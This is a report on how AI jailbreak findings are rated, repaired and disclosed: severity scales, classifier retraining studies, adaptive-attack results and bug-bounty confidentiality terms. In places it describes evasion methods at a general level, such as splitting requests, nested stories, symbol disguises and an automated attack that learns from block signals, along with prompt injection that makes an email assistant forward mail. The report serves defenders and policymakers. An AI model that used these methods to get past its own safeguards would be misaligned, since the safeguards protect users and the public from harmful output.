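| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

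Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak that is hard to carry out but gives expert hackers something new would score high for gain and low for ease. Capability gain is lower if a jailbreak gives many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

A grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the jailbreak is public, easy to use and effective for many tasks.

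Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something severe in itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software; no near-term mitigation exists; or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other open findings. This rule prevents a developer from overriding an inconvenient total, but a developer that grades its own models also decides the four scores, so it could still reach a low total by scoring each axis leniently.

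Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used Java logging library. In two hypothetical cases, a jailbreak leads a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool can, so the capability gain is well above zero. In a third case, a jailbreak leads a present-day model to do essentially the same thing, but every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the gain is zero and the finding is graded CJS-0.

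Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 on this scale if Anthropic's tests were right, even though the technique was simple and newspapers had described it within days. If the technique could have given access to the full abilities of Mythos, the finding might have been CJS-3 or CJS-4. The scale could therefore have reduced the dispute about how serious the finding was to a test of whether the technique lets Fable find or exploit anything that other available models can't.

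Someone would still have to run that test, and developers have an interest in its result. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the bypass was minor at most, though it admits to limited knowledge. But it sees the scale as part of an attempt to write rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber has a similar worry and would prefer an independent standards organisation to maintain the scale.

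### CNAS's four axes

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, a think tank called the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed other axes for the government to use. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) lists them as follows:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many prompts on one subject, or across several subjects.
- **Depth:** whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or while an agent carries out a long task.
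- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the output is, from material that is already available to help with severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one expert team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth has no equivalent on the CJS scale. Depth is useful because a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer may fail before an agent finishes a long attack. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute took hours to develop a jailbreak of Fable for single exchanges and days to extend it to agents' longer tasks. That difference would probably appear only indirectly under CJS, as a change in capability gain or ease of weaponisation.

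CNAS wants the government to match its response to the assessment, from asking for a patch to requiring identity checks or cutting off public access. But CNAS assigns no points to the axes and gives no rule for combining them, so two officials could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to ask for a patch or shut the model down. The axes alone would not have resolved the Fable dispute either, since the main disagreement was about what the technique could unlock.

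### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four components: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical. The components closely resemble the axes of Anthropic's draft.

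Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on the rating. A jailbreak scores 3 for gain if it lets a model carry out cyberattacks about as well as it could without any safeguards. For scope, it scores 0 if it works for a single action or target and 3 if it works in at least two unrelated categories of attack without a redesign.

The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that vendors should handle it under their ordinary policies and conventional security ratings. This is more careful than treating the finding as informational, but it means some jailbreaks will be rated with CVSS, which wasn't designed for them.

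The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The four founders, which are competitors, are close to having a common scale, but their programmes have no finished version to adopt yet. 0DIN already grades reports with its own scale, which it says it uses to sort hundreds of submissions a month.

### Grading a technique that works on many models

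Suppose a jailbreak works on models from three developers. The CJS scale, CNAS's axes and the Forum's framework all grade how many forbidden tasks it works for, but none has an axis for the number of models or products affected. 0DIN's scale does:

| What the scale grades | CJS draft | CNAS | Frontier Model Forum | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains over other tools | Capability gain | Unlocks | Capability gain | – |
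| Range of forbidden tasks | Breadth | Universality | Capability scope | Retargetability |
| Effort needed for an attack | Ease of weaponisation | Partly in diffusion | Ease of deployment | – |
| Ease of obtaining the technique | Discoverability | Diffusion | Ease of discovery | – |
| Length of task | – | Depth | – | – |
| Quality of the output | Partly in capability gain | Partly in unlocks | Partly in capability gain | Fidelity |
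| Vendors and models affected | – | – | – | Blast radius |

Under CNAS's wider proposal, officials would test each reported jailbreak on other companies' models, but the results would not affect the jailbreak's grade on any axis.

For a recurring technique, the missing axis matters less than the way that capability gain works, which can cause the same problem as Google's exclusion of uses already possible with other tools. Let *c* be what an attacker can do with any one of the three models after jailbreaking it, and let *b* be what the attacker can do without a jailbreak. Suppose the models are equally capable. If one developer fixes its model, the attacker can switch to another and still reach *c*. The gain from any single instance is then

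*c* − *c* = 0

while the gain from the technique as a whole is

*c* − *b*

If *c* is much larger than *b*, the technique is dangerous, yet each developer could grade it zero by comparing its own model with the other two. The order of reports would also affect the grades. The first developer to test the technique, before anyone knew that the other models were vulnerable, would measure a gain of *c* − *b*. Once the researcher showed that it worked on the others too, the gain for each would fall to zero, so evidence that more companies had the problem would lower the grade.

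Whether this happens depends on what counts as an available alternative. In describing the baseline, Anthropic mentions scanners, public attack tools and weaker AI models, but it does not distinguish between models that answer freely and models that answer only after the same jailbreak. Of these models, only those that answer freely belong in the baseline, because attackers could still get the answer from them after every developer had fixed the technique.

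In the Fable case, a low score seems reasonable on Anthropic's evidence. The company said public models could find the reported vulnerabilities without a bypass, so attackers could still have used those models after a perfect fix to Fable. A high score also serves little purpose when an equally capable open-weight model has no effective safeguards. Anyone can download such a model and remove its refusals, and the developer can't withdraw the copies.

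That baseline can rise quickly. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, produced 50 complete browser exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. In a different test of exploit writing, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%. The same jailbreak, if it opened up all of Mythos's abilities, might therefore have a lower capability gain in October 2026 than in June. These are one company's measurements of a competitor's model. Running an unrestricted copy of GLM-5.3 also takes a great deal of computing power, so a grader would have to consider which attackers could use it.

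A low score is misleading when the alternatives all share the weakness, as the systems in CERT/CC's note did. Anthropic allows a level to be raised when there is no near-term mitigation, which could help here because a jailbreak that exploits how models generally follow instructions may have none. But raising the level is optional, and each developer would decide separately. It is also unclear how this would apply to a finding whose grading has already stopped at zero.

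0DIN has the opposite problem. Its full formula is:

10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality)

A jailbreak that works for two of three subjects and has an output quality of 80% scores about 5.1 if it affects one of five vendors and one of ten models, and 8.4 if it affects all of them. The formula thus gives higher scores to shared weaknesses, but it doesn't measure whether the output is any better than what a search engine would give. A technique that extracts the same well-known facts from every model could still score 8.4 at 0DIN, but it would be rated CJS-0 under CJS.

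Adding the number of vendors to a severity score can also exaggerate the urgency for each of them. If a developer's model reveals something minor, the developer doesn't have more work to do just because seven other models reveal it too. Graders could instead list the affected vendors next to the severity level, and measure capability gain against what attackers could do if every vendor on the list had blocked the technique. In the example with three models, each developer would then measure a gain of *c* − *b*, no matter which one received the report first.

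## What a fix covers and how long it lasts

A severity grade indicates how urgently a vendor should act, but not what to change. A narrow fix blocks the reported prompt, while a broad one also blocks wordings that nobody has tried yet. The broad fix usually takes more work and may block harmless requests.

### Four kinds of repair

The narrowest fix blocks a known string. Anyone who runs a filter in front of a model can add such a block, and it rarely stops a harmless request because few people type the same text by chance. But it also stops very few attacks. An exact block on one of the 63 similar attacks from the 2026 contest would have missed the other 62. A looser pattern would catch more of them but would also be more likely to block ordinary text.

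A developer, or a deployer with its own classifier, can instead retrain the classifier on examples of the technique so that it learns what the attacks have in common. Without such examples, a classifier may miss a disguised request that it would block if worded plainly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests but did much worse on 300 disguised versions of them.

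Classifiers can also block harmless requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. When role-play jailbreaks appeared, the classifier already caught 97% of them, but it also blocked 67% of harmless requests in the researchers' role-play test. After retraining on both harmful and harmless role-play, it blocked only 1.7% of harmless requests and still caught 98% of the attacks. The repair needed harmless examples as much as harmful ones, but a jailbreak report normally contains only harmful ones.

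Retraining the model itself can cover more products. Only the developer can retrain a closed model, but anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight one. In both cases, it is hard to tell how many refusals of harmless requests a single fix causes.

The broadest fix for prompt injection limits what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. For example, a deployer could stop an assistant from sending mail once it has opened an outside web page. Hidden instructions on that page then couldn't make the assistant forward the user's mail, however they were worded. But the limit covers only the actions the deployer thought to restrict, and it doesn't prevent jailbreaks in which the answer itself is harmful.

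Users lose some functions under such limits. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports tests on simulated robots in which this loss varied widely between guards. RoboSafe, which checked every action just before the robot carried it out, could stop attacks that had evaded all earlier checks, but it also intercepted 91% of safe instructions. With AgentSpec, the robots completed 63.8% of their tasks, compared with 64.8% with no guard. These attacks were jailbreaks, not injections hidden in documents, so the figures are only indirect evidence about email assistants.

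### Learning a family of attacks from a few examples

Experimental evidence supports the objection Barton-Cooper and Gleave raised against Google, that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested five such defences against six published jailbreak strategies, using three now-obsolete models, each behind an input classifier. In the main test, they gave each defence one successful attack per strategy. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations of each attack that made other harmful requests, and the defence learned from these and from harmless requests.

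Retraining the classifier worked best. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of altered versions, which might use a different cipher from the one in the example, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, about 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. Pattern-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind but lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained classifier did. Retraining the classifier raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly.

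However, Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions in advance, and no attacker studied the repaired system and tried to get around it. They warned that attackers who knew the method might do so. They also thought a quick repair might not be enough if a single harmful answer could do great damage.

Sangfor has used a similar process in its commercial product since April 2026. Its staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, from which language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples. The system keeps the most useful samples and trains a new classifier on them and on all those kept from earlier rounds. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some of which were new harmful subjects rather than jailbreaks. It failed twice on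 attacks in a language for which the models wrote poor samples, and staff took over.

Ming and colleagues scored each version with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses attacks or blocks harmless requests. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on published attacks that used the same three jailbreak techniques but came from outside Sangfor's traffic. This suggests that the classifier had learned the techniques and not just the wording Sangfor's customers used.

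Training on a few dozen examples protected the classifier against one family of attacks but did little against the next. The classifier scored 58 at the start on attacks disguised in mathematical symbols and only 69 after five rounds, although two of those rounds had dealt with other jailbreak techniques. Its score rose to 97 once it had trained on examples of the symbol technique. Sangfor employees helped write the paper, but they also released the test sets, so outsiders can check part of it.

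### Anthropic's classifier tests

Anthropic has tried to stop universal jailbreaks before anyone reports them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples based on written categories of harmful and permitted content. People attacked this system for over 3,700 hours, and only one attack fully succeeded, according to UK AISI.

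The 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and used 23% more compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found that attackers could evade it by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. They therefore built classifiers that read each answer together with the question. In the final version, a lightweight check of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version uses about 1% more compute.

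Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
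| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the activation check | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. No jailbreak got answers to all eight questions at the required level, while four had done so against the separate classifiers.

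One success is too few to measure the improvement precisely. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks. If the attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time even with no improvement. The result also depends on who does the testing. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

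### When attackers adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' developers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of them. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

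The defences that failed included the kinds of repair that vendors use. Two defences that added instructions or markings to the prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of adapted ones. A model trained to resist known injections let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adapted ones. Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. As a group, the participants succeeded in every scenario compared, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers still recommend filters as one layer of defence because filters stop less skilled attackers.

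These attackers had advantages that members of the public may lack, including large amounts of computing power and, in the filter tests, the filter's confidence score. But in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated attack that can develop universal jailbreaks by observing only whether the system blocks each input. UK AISI believes it was the first automated attack to beat Anthropic's classifiers, and the first to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from a human-written attack. The announcement cites the 3,700-hour record for Anthropic's system, but that record belongs to the 2025 design, so the result doesn't establish that the January 2026 version fails too. The attack also triggers many blocks while it searches, so a developer could notice it by monitoring accounts as well as single requests.

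UK AISI then took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not confirm that the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-5.6. UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, according to security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. So OpenAI could correctly mark each report as fixed while the underlying technique still worked in another form.

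### How both sets of results can be true

Peng and colleagues measured how well a repair stops attacks like those it was trained on, while Nasr and colleagues measured how well a defence stops someone trying to beat it. A classifier can do well on the first test and badly on the second. The first test is the better guide to how well a defence will stop people who copy a jailbreak from a website, and the second is the better guide when the attacker is a determined specialist.

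Success is also measured differently across the studies. In Anthropic's tests, a universal jailbreak had to produce detailed answers to all eight questions on a few closely guarded subjects. An attack on an email assistant may only need to cause one wrong action. Disguising an attack can make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguised attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A defence that forces attackers to use heavy disguises may therefore reduce the harm even when their attacks succeed.

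A defence that eventually fails can still make attacks slower or more expensive. The time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, although every system it tested remained vulnerable (UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025)). FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its testers found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, and that costs for the four models it tested differed more than a hundredfold. This is consistent with UK AISI's successes against GPT-5.6, since a specialist team may spend more or use better methods.

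How long a repair lasts depends on how quickly attackers find a way around it and how quickly the vendor notices. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours is fast for a repair, but UK AISI found its GPT-5.5 jailbreak in six hours. Quick repairs work best when misuse takes many sessions and the developer can detect it early.

### Whether one vendor's examples protect another

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want vendors to share jailbreak datasets so they can all train better classifiers. How much this helps depends on whether examples from one company's model can train a defence for another's. If they can't, other vendors still learn about the attack from a shared report, but each has to find its own examples before it can fix anything.

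Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) provide the closest measurement in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They write that nobody had systematically studied whether defences transfer between models. Their defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before each user's prompt. They collected 220 examples, found the one that worked best on each of 23 models, and tried it on other models. The study's full collection of models had 82 from 24 providers.

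The defences transferred between models, but they worked less well the more the two models' ordinary answers differed. A defence borrowed from the most similar model cut attack success by 33 percentage points, compared with 29 points for one borrowed from a model by the same company. These figures come from a crude measure that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. When a language model judged the answers, the reductions were 22 and 21 points. A shared developer was therefore a poor guide to which defence would work. Defences from three well-chosen models gave at least 93% of the benefit of choosing from all 23.

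The benefit is doubtful. The models for which Helm and colleagues chose the examples went from answering 73% of harmless requests to answering 41%. Harmful answers to new attacks fell by about as much as answers to harmless requests. The examples may have made the models refuse more of everything, in which case the study provides little evidence about whether knowledge of a particular technique transfers.

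Retrained classifiers might transfer better, because they work on the text of an attack, which is the same whichever model receives it. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers, not on the model behind them. Ming and colleagues report that their process also worked when they built the classifier on other base models, including a Llama model. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that automatically collects public jailbreak datasets and summaries of new attack papers, which makes sense only if examples from elsewhere are useful. Anthropic's activation check is harder to share because it depends on one model's internal workings, although another developer could run the shared prompts through its own model and train a check on the results.

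None of these studies ran the experiment that matters most for disclosure. A researcher would collect examples of one technique on developer A's model, use them to retrain developer B's classifier, and then attack B's product with new variants. They would compare the results with those from two other versions of B's classifier, one trained on examples from B's own model and one with no new training, and count the harmless requests each version blocked. Until someone does this, the claim that shared reports improve defences everywhere is plausible but unmeasured.

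Attacks and defences both seem to transfer best between similar models. Angell and colleagues measured similarity from internal activations and Helm and colleagues from written answers, so models that are similar by one measure may not be similar by the other. If they are, the vendors most likely to share a weakness would also be most likely to benefit from each other's fixes.

### What "fixed" should mean

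For curl, "fixed" meant that an overlong host name always produced an error. A model's output varies, so a vendor can only claim that an attack succeeds less often than some stated rate. Even a low rate leaves room for a persistent attacker. If the new Fable 5 classifier let through 1% of attempts, the upper limit of Anthropic's claim, and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success:

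1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The vendor's own test also has to include enough attempts. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the vendor can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. Ten failed attempts are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 26% (3/*n* is slightly too high for small *n*), while 300 would support a claim of less than 1%. A vendor whose staff tried the prompt a few times without success has little evidence for closing the report.

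If a test uses only the reported prompt, a vendor can pass it by blocking just that prompt, however many attempts the test includes. The test should also include variants that the vendor did not use to develop the fix, some of them written by people trying to get around it, and harmless requests in the same style. It should run on the version that customers use, since UK AISI's problem with GPT-5.5 was in the configuration. A vendor might then report that the technique succeeded in no more than 2 of 1,000 attempts across 50 variants and that the product wrongly refused 1% of similar harmless requests, and state which version it tested.

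Sangfor already uses such a rule. It releases a new classifier only if the classifier scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the score on the new threat is below 90, the system generates new training data. For scores in between, it runs another round of training. Earlier fixes have lasted well because each round reuses the earlier data. The score for jailbreaks in classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth.

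However, the rule compares each version only with the one before, so four successive drops of 5 points would all pass, even though together they would take a score from 95 to 75. A vendor can close this gap by comparing every new version with the score at which it first declared the technique fixed, and reopening the report if the new version scores lower. A deployer needs to run the same test whenever it moves to another model, because the developer's result applies only to the version the developer tested.

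## Embargoes and confidentiality agreements

An embargo, which keeps a flaw secret while vendors fix it, works best when few attackers know the flaw and vendors can fix it soon. Both conditions are doubtful for a technique that works on many vendors' models, because other people may find it independently and some vendors may never fix it completely. Some AI programmes require a confidentiality agreement, which can keep a jailbreak secret even after the vendor has dealt with it.

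### The 90-day clock

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. Its *90+30 policy* gives vendors 90 days to release a patch after the team reports a flaw. If a vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. A patch on day 47 therefore leads to publication on day 77. If the vendor has no patch by day 90, the team publishes anyway. A vendor can ask for up to 14 more days, in which case the team publishes on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.

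Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. Such delays are harmful because attackers regularly find the same flaws as defenders. Google (2015) gave a similar reason when it adopted the 90-day deadline for the whole company, and called 90 days a middle-of-the-road choice.

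Google Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws by July 2025, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them within the deadline, counting extensions. As of 3 November, its public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, listed 57 fixed flaws from 2026 reports, half of them fixed within 42 days. Another six were overdue, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) also sets a 90-day deadline for flaws that its model Claude finds in other people's software. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 30 days, it aims to bring in an outside coordinator. When a pattern affects many projects at once, it aims to give every maintainer the necessary information before publication. That approach would suit a transferable technique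 well, but the policy covers software flaws that Anthropic finds, not jailbreaks that outsiders report to it.

### When the clock starts

If a researcher applies the 90+30 rule separately to each vendor affected by a technique, the vendor that fixes it first effectively sets the deadline for the others. For example, a researcher might report a jailbreak to vendor A on 1 March, test it on other models, and report it to vendor B on 1 April. If vendor A fixed it in ten days, the details from A's case would become public on 10 April, 30 days after the fix. Vendor B would have known about the jailbreak for nine days and would still have 81 days left before its own deadline.

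The researcher could set one disclosure deadline for all vendors, but would have to choose when to start counting. If the period starts with the first report, vendors notified later get less time. If it starts with the last report, the first vendor's users may wait longer for public information, and the deadline can keep moving as the researcher finds more affected products. One compromise is to count from the first report but guarantee every later recipient a minimum period, such as 30 days. A vendor that nobody knew was affected would still get no private warning.

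Deployers may also depend on a developer's fix. In Project Zero's usual work, a chip maker may finish a patch long before phone makers add it to their products. Willis (2025) calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero's tracker lists 57 fixed flaws, but the date when the fix first protected a user's device is known for only 11 of them.

To shorten the gap, the team began a trial in July 2025 in which it announces each report within about a week. The notice names the vendor and product and gives the reporting date and deadline, but no technical details. AI deployers could use similar notices to learn that the model they build on has an open problem. They could then ask the developer about it or delay a risky feature, but they would need more detail to design a specific defence.

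Willis argues that such notices don't help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. The same argument applies to notices about a jailbreak on a single model. But if eight notices with the same date named eight AI companies, attackers would have reason to think that one technique works on all of them, and might put more effort into finding it. A coordinator could reduce this risk by giving the notice only to affected companies, but would then miss some of them.

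### When the clock stops

When a model runs on the vendor's servers, most users get a fix as soon as the vendor installs it, so the 30 days for installing patches would often be unnecessary. Deployers that still use an older version may need the time. Copies of an open-weight model may never receive the fix, in which case no waiting period will protect all of their users.

It is also unclear what fix should end the embargo. The parties could require each vendor to show that the technique and its variants succeed less often than an agreed rate. This would give the embargo a testable end, but one vendor that never met the standard could keep the technique secret indefinitely. 0DIN's policy carries a similar risk, because 0DIN publishes a model flaw only once it no longer materially affects mainstream models. The techniques that affect the most vendors, which deployers and researchers most need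 to understand, could therefore remain secret the longest.

A fixed date avoids that problem and gives vendors a reason to hurry. On Anthropic's draft scale, a public technique scores higher for discoverability than a confidential one, so a vendor that knows publication is a week away should grade the technique as if it were already public. Otherwise, it may give low priority to something about to become urgent.

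When a vendor decides not to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and treats the report as an ordinary bug that people can discuss freely. It says this encourages vendors to assess reports carefully. Applied to jailbreaks, the rule would let a researcher publish as soon as a vendor declined to act. That seems reasonable for a prompt that makes a model swear, but dangerous for one that produces instructions for a biological weapon. One vendor's refusal could also expose the customers of seven others that were still working on a fix. A vendor that excludes jailbreaks from its bounty may still be willing to fix them, so the researcher would need an explicit answer.

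The team also argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little to help attackers. Most of its reports describe only one part of a longer attack, and an attacker skilled enough to complete the rest could usually find another flaw. It acknowledges that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little extra work. Many jailbreaks need little, because the attacker only has to copy a prompt and change the request. The argument that deadlines work as an incentive still applies to jailbreaks, but the evidence that missed deadlines cause little harm comes from a different kind of flaw.

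### What researchers may publish

OpenAI and Anthropic have stricter publication rules for biology jailbreaks than Project Zero has for software. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) requires accepted applicants to sign a confidentiality agreement. In the April 2026 round, the agreement covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* (2025) had the same rule.

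Participants in Anthropic's biology programme may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose jailbreaks (including resolved ones), the test questions, the models under test, the safeguards or the identities of other participants. Anthropic gives no end date for these restrictions.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement, allows reports to other vendors, and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

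Anthropic's public bug bounty has a third set of terms. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to tell nobody about a flaw until they have its written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. It also promises never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other organisations' services. Since the bounty excludes jailbreaks, someone who reports one by e-mail can't be sure that the promise applies.

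| Programme | Confidentiality agreement | Publication | Reports to other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Required | April 2026 terms cover all prompts, outputs, findings and communications | No exception in the published terms |
| Anthropic, biology | Required | Only with consent, even for resolved jailbreaks | Apparently only with consent |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | None | After agreeing the timing | Allowed |
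| Anthropic, public bug bounty (excludes jailbreaks) | None in the published rules | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws |

The timing supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that outside pressure made Anthropic's cyber programme more open, but there is also a practical reason to treat the two subjects differently. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, defenders who learn about it can fix it, but there may be no comparable fix after a model has given someone detailed help with a pathogen.

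### How one agreement can leave other vendors uninformed

Suppose a researcher in Anthropic's biology programme finds a universal jailbreak that also works on models from OpenAI and Google. The researcher apparently needs Anthropic's consent to tell those companies, because they are outside the programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, because neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's terms clearly permit a report to a second vendor. A cautious researcher would ask Anthropic first and, if it refused or didn't reply, might never tell OpenAI and Google.

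In its general disclosure policy, by contrast, Anthropic asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected organisation. A researcher who does so could break the terms of the company's biology programme.

A researcher who joins both OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes may still be unable to report the same jailbreak to both companies. On a strict reading, a jailbreak submitted to OpenAI is a finding under OpenAI's agreement, and the researcher would need permission before submitting it to Anthropic. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but OpenAI's agreement could prevent it from receiving one. The order in which the researcher contacted the companies would then determine which of them could fix the problem.

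The terms also make it harder to show that a jailbreak transfers to another vendor's model. A participant in Anthropic's programme can't share the programme's secret test questions with another vendor. To show that the jailbreak is equally serious there, the participant would have to write new questions and find a biologist to judge the answers. The second vendor might reasonably doubt that the two tests were comparable.

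The vendor can pass on the information. Anthropic reserves the right to share or publish submitted data for safety research, model development and related purposes, so its agreement restricts the researcher more than the company. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process in which developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. But the right to share doesn't oblige Anthropic to do so. A company that warns a competitor takes on work and some risk of a leak, while the competitor's users get most of the benefit.

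Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to use it more and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, a researcher who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one member can't tell whether the others are likely to learn of the jailbreak.

### The case for strict secrecy

A software embargo usually ends with publication because the public then has more to gain from the details than attackers do. Users learn why they should install a patch, and other researchers can look for similar flaws. Users of a hosted AI model have nothing to install, and few people need the exact wording of a biology jailbreak. Publishing it has less benefit, and a single misuse could harm many people. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with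 explosives and attack plans. Such a group may lack the skill to develop a new universal jailbreak but could easily copy a published one.

A jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked on Claude may still work on a competitor's product, an open-weight model or a later version of Claude. Publishing it could therefore give the public a working jailbreak, which is a good reason for Anthropic's confidentiality agreement to cover resolved jailbreaks. The same risk is an equally good reason to tell other vendors, who can't protect their users from a jailbreak they don't know about. The agreement's weakness is that it restricts telling those vendors in the same way as it restricts publication.

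Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements under which researchers would keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Researchers could also report a jailbreak to governments and other affected developers. This would preserve most of the protection against copying. However, a general description may reveal more about a jailbreak than about a conventional flaw. Someone who reads that a program writes past the end of a memory area still has to find where, but learning that a model accepts requests inside two nested stories gives them much of the method. For the most dangerous subjects, researchers might have to publish only the vendor, the severity and the date of the fix.

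Vendors can also limit the risk by restricting who takes part. Parsons quotes the NCSC as saying that invitation-only programmes make risks easier to manage, while open ones attract more varied reports. The NCSC suggests letting anyone participate but giving trusted testers more access. A vendor running such a programme could accept a biology jailbreak from a stranger without sharing its test questions, so that person might not need to sign a broad confidentiality agreement.

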